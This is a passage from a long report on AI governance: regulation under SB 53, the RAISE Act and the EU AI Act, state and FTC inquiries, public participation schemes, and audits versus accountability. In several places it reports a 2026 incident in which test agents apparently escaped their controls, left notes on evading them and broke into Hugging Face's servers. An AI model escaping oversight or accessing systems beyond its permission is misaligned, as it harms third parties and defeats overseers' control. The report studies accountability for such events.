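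The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold and far larger fines:

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | Much the same group | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
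| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties in force since August 2025, with enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

For a company with annual turnover of $30 billion, 3% comes to $900 million, the equivalent of 900 maximum fines under SB 53.

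Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the five days began when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face, a report would have been due by 25 July, four days after the company publicly disclosed the incident. The deadline would not have made the news public any sooner, but it might have forced OpenAI to give a regulator more than the seven bullet points it gave the public that month.

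The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Three weeks after the agents entered Hugging Face's servers, it gained the power to evaluate models itself, restrict access to the European market and impose fines (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. By September the tone had changed, and a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

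In October Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, announced that the EU AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The office had found the documents that both companies supplied voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). As of late November, the Commission's public enforcement against the two companies had not gone beyond these questions, and it had announced no fine or restriction.

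The Commission may not have jurisdiction over the July incident. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test, and lawyers disagree (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. OpenAI can argue that this exemption covers its test, at least for the research model it never planned to release. But the Act also tells providers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's "development", which would make little sense if development were wholly exempt. The Commission would have a stronger case if any of the other models in the test were already on sale in Europe. Even then, its most severe sanction, a recall, could not apply to the research model, which was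 never sold.

### Inquiries under older laws

American officials have mostly relied on laws that do not mention AI. In October, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could be costly and force it to change how it designs its models.

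The commission enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. For example, a company that falsely tells customers it tests its models under constant supervision may have deceived them even if no customer lost anything. The ban fits the July incident fairly well, since OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. However, the commission usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order governing the company's conduct and can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

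In June, before the break-in, a group of state attorneys general requested documents about OpenAI's activities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*). In early August the coalition of 15 states told the company to preserve all its records of the incident. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that these included notes an agent had left for itself on escaping its controls. Axios took the request as a sign of possible scrutiny under consumer protection, privacy or computer crime laws. Such a letter doesn't require a company to explain anything, but a court is likely to penalize a company that destroys evidence after receiving one.

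Delaware has since served its own investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). It has more leverage than most states because its attorney general, like California's, can enforce the terms of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

Bonta's lawsuit is the most serious action any regulator has taken over the incident. He is suing the OpenAI Foundation and the company under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. A public nuisance interferes with a right shared by the whole community, as when a factory pollutes a river, and the state doesn't have to identify an individual victim. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that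 he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

The nuisance claim could go either way. California's courts have accepted a broad version of the doctrine, and in 2017 an appeal court upheld a ruling that made former paint manufacturers pay to remove lead paint from old houses. Oklahoma's supreme court refused in 2021 to extend nuisance law to opioid marketing. OpenAI will probably argue that its tests have ended or changed, so there is nothing left to stop. Against that, Bonta cites the 80 losses of control and what he calls the company's failure to disclose "the full universe of incidents" it knows about.

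A state can subpoena a company, but if the company discloses little, officials must still persuade a judge to order more. Bonta says that OpenAI responded to his office's subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

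### The testing bill and Senator Cantwell's framework

Congress could give a federal agency the right to examine models directly. Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part before deploying an advanced system, and deploying without complying would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The minimum penalty for one day would equal SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation.

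The programme would evaluate the risk of "adverse AI incidents", a broad term. Roll Call's examples include loss of control, a foreign adversary using a system as a weapon, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The last is unusual. SB 53 offers nothing to a translator who loses her job to a system that works as intended, whereas this bill would at least require an agency to consider losses like hers. But the bill's main requirement applies before deployment, so it might not have stopped OpenAI from testing a model the company never meant to release.

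In September Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The House speaker, Mike Johnson, indicated that his chamber would not act before the November elections, and President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

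On 7 October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, unveiled a rival plan for a comprehensive framework to address "catastrophic" risks from AI (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). It had little chance of passing in a Republican Senate. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, which would normally put Cantwell in line to chair the committee. Trump could still veto any resulting bill.

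### Federal preemption of state laws

Under preemption, federal law displaces state law. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* summarises the Trump administration's argument that 50 sets of state rules would hold back innovation and be especially hard on start-ups. The point about start-ups hardly applies to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whatever its merits for AI laws in general, because few start-ups have revenue of $500 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the state bills on frontier models as converging on published safety frameworks, which makes differences between state laws less of a problem for the largest companies.

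Two attempts to preempt state AI laws through Congress had failed by the end of 2025. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to enact a framework of "minimally burdensome" rules in place of state regulation (Hayden, 2026, in *Patchwork or Consensus*).

In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Democrat who later drafted the CLAIM Act on liability, proposed a compromise. Their draft would write existing federal AI programmes into law and preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*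 (2026). Three years is a long time in this field, given that SB 53 went from Wiener's proposal to the first alleged violations in less than half that time.

As of early December 2026 Congress had not passed any such law, so SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act is due to take effect in January. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argued in late November that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). This is right about a president acting alone, because an executive order binds federal officials and not the states. A federal agency can sometimes override state law, but only if Congress has given it the authority. The administration could therefore use the courts to weaken particular state laws, but would need Congress to remove them all at once.

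### Whether regulators can be competent and independent

Regulators have far fewer specialists than the companies they regulate. When the EU AI Office gained its powers, the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Defenders of SB 53 reply that a state doesn't need to know how to build a model to regulate its developer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, calls for a division of labour in which companies design their own safety practices, because they have the expertise, and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies would then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better rules.

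Regulators can assess some of what AI developers do without technical expertise, but not all of it. An official with no training in machine learning could have asked OpenAI whether its monitors were running on the July tests, and understood the reply. Judging whether a test for deception actually detects it takes specialists. In an open letter in November, European campaigners and researchers similarly complained that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including how much computing power a company has used. The AI Office has begun building this capacity by appointing a lead scientific adviser and opening channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which bring in knowledge it would otherwise have to find itself.

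A regulator with enough experts might still serve the industry instead of the public, a failure known as capture. Capture can begin before the regulator exists. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by technology companies. People also move between the industry and its regulators. Of those who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one author has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another author now works for the California office that receives SB 53's incident reports. Moves like the last one also supply regulators with expertise. OpenAI may have asked for a stronger SB 53 because it learned from what happened in July, or because it wants to help write rules that it now expects anyway.

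Having several regulators may be the best protection against capture. The 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August are all Republicans (Mack 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*), while Bonta is a Democrat, and it would be hard for a company to win over all of them and the European Commission. Having several also limits the opposite danger, that a government will use its powers against a company it dislikes. Anthropic says this has happened to it in its dispute with the Pentagon. The drawback is duplication, since OpenAI now has to answer overlapping questions from Washington, Brussels and a growing number of state capitals. Full preemption would remove much of that duplication, but it would leave Americans dependent on a single regulator that Congress has not yet created.

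## Accountability to the people affected

Regulators question developers on the public's behalf, but members of the public can rarely question them directly. Stakeholder participation would let the people affected by a decision help make or review it.

The moral case for participation is that people who bear a risk are entitled to a say in it. A surgeon needs the patient's consent even though the surgeon knows more about the operation. Hugging Face bore much of the risk when OpenAI tested its models with reduced safeguards, but had no say in that decision. Developers can't get the consent of everybody their models might affect, so supporters of participation usually ask for a say in decisions rather than the power to block them.

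People also notice harms that experts miss. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans wrote rules for a chatbot. One rule was that it should be understanding of people with disabilities and adapt to them. The list that Anthropic was using to train its Claude models discouraged discrimination but did not focus specifically on accessibility. Somebody who struggles to use a screen is more likely to think of accessibility than a researcher who does not.

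These arguments are stronger for some decisions than for others. A group of ordinary people could sensibly decide how much danger a test may pose to outsiders, but they could not have spotted the warning signs inside OpenAI in May.

### Arnstein's ladder

Organisations use the word "participation" for anything from a leaflet to a share of the votes. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the American government on citizen participation in city planning, ranked the forms it can take on a ladder with eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials hold meetings to win people over or to treat their attitudes as the problem. Arnstein called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because citizens may speak but officials can ignore them. Citizens share power only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

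A developer that publishes the rules for its models is informing people. If it asks what they think, it is consulting them. It shares power with them only if it needs their agreement to change the rules.

*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) uses the ladder to sort the methods known to people in the AI industry. It puts surveys at the bottom and citizens' juries, in which a small group of ordinary people hears evidence and reaches a verdict, near the top. This ranking gives too much credit to the format. A survey that the company had promised to follow would give people more power than a citizens' jury whose verdict it could ignore.

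Judged by who made the final decision, the main public exercises on AI since 2023 have mostly been consultation:

| Exercise | Who took part | What they did | What the organiser did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023) | 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region | Proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on them | Trained an experimental model on the rules |
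| Community Forum on generative AI (Meta, 2023) | About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Discussed how chatbots should behave | Published the results |
| Collective alignment (OpenAI, 2025) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English | Ranked chatbots' answers to contentious questions | Changed some of its rules for models |
| Engaged California (state government, 2026) | Any resident who wanted to join | Told the state what they wanted from AI policy | Published a report to guide policy |

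### Rules written by the public

Collective Constitutional AI went furthest in giving the public a say. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. During training, the model compares possible answers and learns to prefer those that fit the principles. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, wanted to find out what would happen if the public wrote the list.

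The organisers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot study without this filter had produced poor data. But AI can also affect people who have never heard of it, and the filter left them out. Participants used an online tool called Polis to vote on short statements, and could then add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

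After removing duplicates, nonsense and abuse, the researchers had 275 statements left. They also removed requests that this kind of training could not meet, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". The exercise let participants influence what a chatbot said, but gave them no say in how Anthropic ran its business.

To choose among the statements, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, they estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scored 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. One with 95% and 30% support scored only 0.285, even if the first group was much larger. The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

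*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring answers much of this objection, since either group could block a rule that the other liked. But it protects only groups that show up in the voting patterns, and people with a rare disability would probably be too few and too scattered to form such a group.

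About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and was more inclined to tell the chatbot what to do than what to avoid. Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, and Huang and colleagues compared them:

- **Ability.** The public's model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics. The company's model scored 72.4% and 85.2%.
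- **Bias.** The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine social categories tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability.
- **Helpfulness.** Human raters saw no significant difference.
- **Harmlessness.** Raters preferred the company's model by 22 points on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A gap of that size means winning about 53 comparisons out of 100.
- **Political opinions.** The public's model matched the views of Americans slightly less well right across the political spectrum, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

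Huang and colleagues call the two models equivalent in harmlessness, though they report a gap that was barely statistically significant. The small loss in harmlessness is worth the reduction in bias. The public's model was also more likely to answer some factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the scientific consensus, while the company's model refused to answer. The results suggest that ordinary people can write rules for a chatbot about as well as its developer can, at least in one country and with a model from 2023. They don't show how faithfully either model followed its rules, because nobody could measure that directly.

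The effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. The participants came close to partnership with Anthropic on the experimental model but were only consulted on Claude itself.

### Consultations by OpenAI, Meta and California

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, $100,000 each to work out how to consult the public. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that one team produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported. But it also reports that public opinion often changed, sometimes from day to day, and that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. A company that consults the public only once, and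 only people who are easy to reach online, may therefore get a more favorable answer than it should.

OpenAI then set up its own team, which ran the 2025 survey on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their rankings, without reading the rules. An OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time.

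That figure probably makes OpenAI look better than it should, because the company chose the prompts and used its own model to judge what the Model Spec required. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model read the rules. A model trained to please people will tend to agree with them regardless of the rules.

The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. Researchers and an AI model turned them into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), one adopted change made clear that models may write political material for a broad audience about any politician or party. OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals with considerable support, one to allow political messages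 tailored to particular people and one to allow erotica for consenting adults.

OpenAI had a good reason to reject tailored political messages, because the participants had judged single answers and nobody had asked them what might happen if a campaign sent out millions of such messages. But OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants, so they could not object if it had misunderstood them. The arrangement has not changed much since. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public feedback among the reasons for updating the rules, but the "cross-functional stakeholders" who approve the final text are OpenAI's own staff.

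Meta has consulted the public in ways that give people more time to think. It worked with the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, on citizens' assemblies about climate misinformation, and then with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a 2023 Community Forum about generative AI. Forum participants read briefing material, talked in small groups and questioned experts, and researchers surveyed them before and after. Majorities accepted chatbots that seem human or remember past conversations, as long as users know about it. These answers are better informed than quick reactions to a prompt, but Meta was free to ignore them.

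Governor Gavin Newsom launched the Engaged California exercise statewide in May 2026, after a pilot on recovery from the Los Angeles fires had produced 19 recommendations. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support: making AI companies accountable for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. One participant wanted the state to make companies "open up their black box".

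The participants in Engaged California volunteered, so they may be angrier or more enthusiastic about AI than other Californians. This too was consultation, although voters can at least remove a state government that ignores them. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor will decide what happens to the recommendations.

### Why companies seldom share decisions

Groves and colleagues of the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed nine people from AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. Most of them approved of public participation, but few could describe a project in which they had used it. The method they mentioned most often was consulting outside experts, which does not involve the public.

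They gave several reasons. Participation takes time and money, and its benefits are hard to measure. It is usually nobody's job, and staff who push for it may get no credit. Few engineers are trained to work with community groups. Publishing the results may give away commercial secrets or attract bad press. Some staff also worried about exploiting the people they consulted. One interviewee remembered the team being told to "go back and get a different answer" after a project produced unwelcome findings. The same interviewee doubted that public criticism could change much, because five years of hostile headlines had not affected the share price or revenue.

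General-purpose models make all this harder. The developer of a model that writes code, poems and legal letters does not know even roughly whom to ask, whereas the developer of a tool for scheduling hospital appointments knows that it will affect patients and staff. One interviewee said that a discussion of AI in general terms lacked focus and had no useful impact on the company.

The sample was small, and many of the interviewees were already interested in the subject, so participation was probably even rarer than they suggested. Since then, online tools have made it easier to consult a thousand people, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done. But Groves and colleagues also found that participants had no part in decisions and little lasting influence, which still fairly describes the OpenAI survey. Some interviewees wanted regulators to require participation, and two pointed to how patients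 are involved in the American approval process for medical devices. Others expected companies to look for ways around any such rule.

### Unpaid labour and decoration

More participation isn't necessarily better for the participants. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn against "participation-washing", which means involving people to make a project look more democratic than it is. They note that people already take part in AI on a vast scale, mostly without being asked. Wikipedia's volunteers write text that developers use for training, and web users label images when they pick out photographs of traffic lights to prove they are human. Sloane and colleagues regard this as work and think people should be able to refuse it or get paid for it.

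Consultation can add to that unpaid work. The OpenAI survey produced thousands of rankings with written reasons, the kind of material developers use to train models. OpenAI published the data for other researchers, so it was useful to the industry whether or not the participants got the rules they wanted. Companies can address this part of the objection fairly easily by paying participants properly and asking their consent to each use of their answers.

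It is hard to stop consultation from becoming a formality. Sloane and colleagues give the example of cities that require a public workshop before approving a building project. Property developers hold the workshop to get the permit, and can then ignore what people said. A law that only required AI companies to consult the public might have the same result.

Sloane and colleagues would prefer long-term partnerships that benefit both sides. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) describes these partnerships as ones in which communities help decide whether a model should exist, and connects them to the upper part of Arnstein's ladder. But Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can do this, because companies make money by selling one product in many places, while a partnership depends on knowing one place well. Their objection applies to Collective Constitutional AI, since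 Americans wrote its rules and people in other countries might have written different ones. Still, asking 1,000 Americans is better than relying on a few dozen employees in San Francisco, and a company could repeat the exercise elsewhere.

In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues see promise in participation but suggest considering who should benefit most from it. At OpenAI, participation gave the company data, legitimacy and some better wording, while participants had a small influence on a few rules.

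### Whether participation can be accountability

Bovens would not count any of these exercises as accountability, because they come before the decision and "lack the element of justification, judgement and consequences".

He is right about the exercises so far. The people who wrote the public constitution had no right to an explanation of why Anthropic took so little of it into Claude. They could not make anyone answer their questions, and nothing would have happened to the company if they had disapproved.

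The argument from timing is weaker, because developers release one model after another. If a public panel examined how OpenAI had tested its last model and then advised on the next, it would be judging past conduct and contributing to a future decision at the same meeting. Bovens admits that the line between the two can be thin in practice. Taking part in a decision is also conduct that someone can be asked to justify. A parliament, for example, may question a minister about their part in negotiations with other governments.

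His distinction is still useful because the two roles can conflict. People who helped approve a risky test have a reason to defend it when it goes wrong. It would be safer to have one group of citizens advise on the rules and another judge whether the company kept them. Participation can also help other forums. If a representative group had said beforehand how quickly developers should warn outsiders about an escaped agent, an auditor or a court could have applied a standard in July that the company had not written itself.

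### Standing panels with a right to answers

Justification is the easiest of the missing elements to add. The parliament of Belgium's small German-speaking community has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. The council's members, drawn by lot, choose subjects for citizens' assemblies. Politicians don't have to accept an assembly's recommendations, but they must respond and explain any rejections.

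A developer could set up a similar panel. Its members would be chosen by lot and paid, and they could send the company written questions that it would have to answer by a deadline. If the answers were poor, the panel could publish its opinion of them. This would give the panel most of what Bovens requires, but bad publicity would be the only consequence for the developer unless a law or contract added a stronger one.

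Confidentiality would be an obstacle, since a developer will not show its security arrangements to randomly chosen members of the public. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) tests a possible solution, in which AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. In principle, the agents could discuss private information that a company can't readily share with the people themselves. Most of the 746 people who tried the system would rather have taken part themselves, but they preferred being represented by the agents to giving their views to a single AI model. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using the single model and taking part themselves.

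A serious flaw, however, is that agents told to talk more or cooperate less had more influence on the outcome. This would favor people who know how to instruct an AI system. Members of the public would also have to trust an AI agent to represent them in judging an AI company, possibly the one that built it.

A panel in one country also leaves out most of the people affected by frontier AI. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of developers and national governments. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign launched with a white paper in 2026, wants local assemblies and global deliberation to feed into international talks on AI. In July it sent recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. A global assembly would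 have a better claim to speak for the people affected than any panel of Americans, but it could not make developers respond unless governments gave it that power.

### Worker representation

Workers have often had more success than the general public because they can withhold their labour. Sloane and colleagues trace participatory design to Scandinavia in the 1970s, where workers helped to design the technology they would use in their jobs. In German companies with more than 2,000 workers, employees elect half of the supervisory board, but shareholders can effectively choose the chair, who has the deciding vote in a tie.

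Employees on a developer's board could warn the other directors directly, but they might not represent people outside the company well. Many AI employees own shares in their company, and OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the board in 2023.

People whose work AI threatens have a clearer interest in restraint, and some have obtained enforceable terms. After a strike in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract under which studios can't make them use AI and must tell them when material they receive is AI-generated. The contract binds the companies that use AI, not those that develop it. Agreements like this are also little help to freelance translators, who have no single employer to bargain with. In the United States, freelancers who bargain together may break competition law.

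### Independent public-interest bodies

Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, written by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, proposes bodies independent of both companies and states, including oversight boards, watchdogs, academic laboratories and councils of users.

The model is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on its platforms. The board has 21 members from around the world, and its rulings on particular cases bind the company. When Meta took down a video by the Taiwanese authorities warning about scams, the board overturned the decision and Meta restored the video. A private company's rules can therefore include a court-like body with the power to reverse the company's decisions.

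The founding member acknowledges the board's weaknesses. Meta chose many of the first members and is still the board's only source of funding, though the board now recruits its own members. The board's broader recommendations are not binding, although a committee tracks what Meta does about them. Too many members are lawyers, and too few come from outside North America and Europe.

Just Security therefore recommends that an AI oversight body choose its own members from open nominations and get its money from an industry-wide fund. Its decisions would bind companies, and it could investigate emerging risks before anybody was harmed. People who contributed evidence would find out whether the company had acted on it. These proposals would supply the judgement and consequences that public consultations lack. But a body that picks its own members and answers "only to the public interest" would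 also need somebody to check it, because no specific person or group would have the job of questioning its decisions.

Deciding who could bring a case would also be difficult. A user whose post disappears knows that Meta removed it, but people harmed by an AI system may not know that a model was involved. The World Bank set up an Inspection Panel in 1993 that two or more people can ask to investigate whether the Bank broke its own policies, if they believe one of its projects has harmed them or is likely to. A comparable panel for AI could let outsiders challenge a developer's compliance with its safety framework without first proving a loss in court. But the Inspection Panel reports to the Bank's directors, who decide what to do about its findings. An AI panel would need binding powers, or the people affected would again have to rely on the company's board.

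## Whether passing a safety audit makes a company answerable

Nobody has yet set up an AI panel with binding powers, but auditors already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. If the auditors conclude that a company's models are safe, it is fair to ask what a panel, court or regulator would add.

One answer is that accountability would add little once a company has passed a safety audit, because accountability exists mainly to prevent harm and verified safety does that directly. Most people would sensibly choose a safe model from a company that answers to nobody over a dangerous one from a company that answers to everybody. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) gives this view some support by describing rewards and punishments as mere tools for steering developers towards better conduct.

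The opposing view is that technical assurance shows only whether a system or company meets a standard, not who chose the standard, who may object to it or what happens if the company falls short. Kun ultimately takes this view, writing that "if there is no sanction, then there is no accountability".

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial audit which shows that a company owes more than it owns. The company may be insolvent, but it has not failed its audit, because the auditors' job was to establish the facts. Its creditors and a bankruptcy court, not the auditors, decide what happens next.

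| | Technical assurance | Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Does the system or company meet the standard? | Why did the company act as it did, and was that acceptable? |
| Who sets the standard | Often the developer, or experts who work with it | A legislature, a court or another body that the developer does not control |
| Who receives the answer | Usually the developer, and sometimes a regulator; the public may get a redacted version | The forum |
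| Who may challenge it | The developer, which can correct factual errors | The forum, the company and, if the forum will hear them, the people affected |
| What follows from failure | A finding, which the developer may or may not act on | Possible consequences, such as damages or a fine |
| Whether anyone can question building the system at all | Rarely, because the check usually takes the project for granted | Yes, if the forum's powers extend that far |

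Kun compared the steps of accountability with the seven stages of an AI audit, which other researchers had drawn up after reviewing 435 auditing tools. No stage explicitly provided for discussion between the company and its judges, and the nearest thing to a sanction was publicising the results. A more thorough audit would not close this gap, because even the highest AI Assurance Level would only make the answer to the same question more certain.

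Assurance and accountability can work together, though. In many places, drivers must have their cars inspected, and a car that fails may not go back on the road. The mechanic provides the assurance, but legislators wrote the rules and the police enforce them.

### A model that passes every test

Suppose a developer releases a translation model. Auditors confirm that it will not help anyone build a weapon, is hard to steal and does what its users ask. Within two years, most of a country's translators have lost most of their income.

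The auditors found that the model met the standard. The developer and a group of safety experts had written that standard, and it did not mention jobs, which the framework proposed by Brundage and colleagues also leaves out. The developer's board received the full report, while the translators could read a summary that described the model as working well. A translator could challenge the result only by showing that the model had failed a test. It had not failed any, so the audit led to no further action.

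Nobody asked whether the developer should have built the model, either. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, quotes two scholars who think a focus on audits discourages this sort of question: "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?"

A forum might not help the translators either. A court would probably find no defect, and a legislature might decide that cheap translation was worth the loss of jobs. It might also conclude that the employers who stopped hiring translators were as responsible as the developer. But legislators, unlike auditors, could make the company explain itself, tax it, or pay for retraining.

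Election fraud is an easier case for the defenders of assurance. If a political campaign used the same model to forge messages giving voters the wrong polling date, auditors could close this gap in the standard by adding such misuse to their tests. But a model that can write a persuasive lie can also write a persuasive campaign letter, so how much legitimate persuasion to give up to prevent fraud would still be a political choice.

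### Who writes the standard

AI Now's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) objects that firms were already selling audits although nobody had agreed which harms to look for. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires audits for systemic risks to fundamental rights, a category so broad that a company or its auditor can concentrate on the risks that threaten the company least. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first firms to audit algorithms, said she would never take on "auditing Facebook" because the harms were too diffuse to fit a template.

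AI Now also argues that audits suit the industry. They prescribe a process but don't forbid anything, so a company can treat them as a cost of doing business. Much of the work of finding harm falls on researchers and the affected communities, who have the least money for it. Campaigners and politicians who are busy with audits may also neglect firmer rules.

The record since 2023 partly supports AI Now's prediction. California passed SB 53 and is now suing OpenAI, so audits have not displaced other measures there. The White House accord fits the prediction much better, because the administration accepted a promise of auditors from companies it prefers not to regulate.

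AI Now does not object to technical inspection itself. It contrasts broad audits with investigations like the Australian competition regulator's inquiry into the algorithms of Trivago, a travel website. In those investigations, officials have a clear standard of harm to apply and can consider the technical evidence alongside testimony from executives. AI Now also saw promise in audits of how companies make decisions, and Brundage and colleagues have since included such audits in their plan.

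Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, raised the question of who sets safety standards in the title of a 2023 *Science* article, "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" According to Lazar's summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, they oppose a narrowly technical approach and want more work on AI as part of the social systems around it. For instance, a laboratory test can show how well a model forges a letter from an election office. Whether such letters would keep people from voting depends on how voters get their news and whether they trust officials. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* notes that safety engineers have long used this approach.

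Defining safety more broadly does not settle whose terms are used to judge AI. In a speech timed for a summit on AI safety in November 2023, Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, counted threats to individuals, communities and institutions as safety issues. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, observed that the speech still based policy on "safe AI". A translator contesting the use of AI in her trade would have to present her complaint as a safety problem, even though it may not be one.

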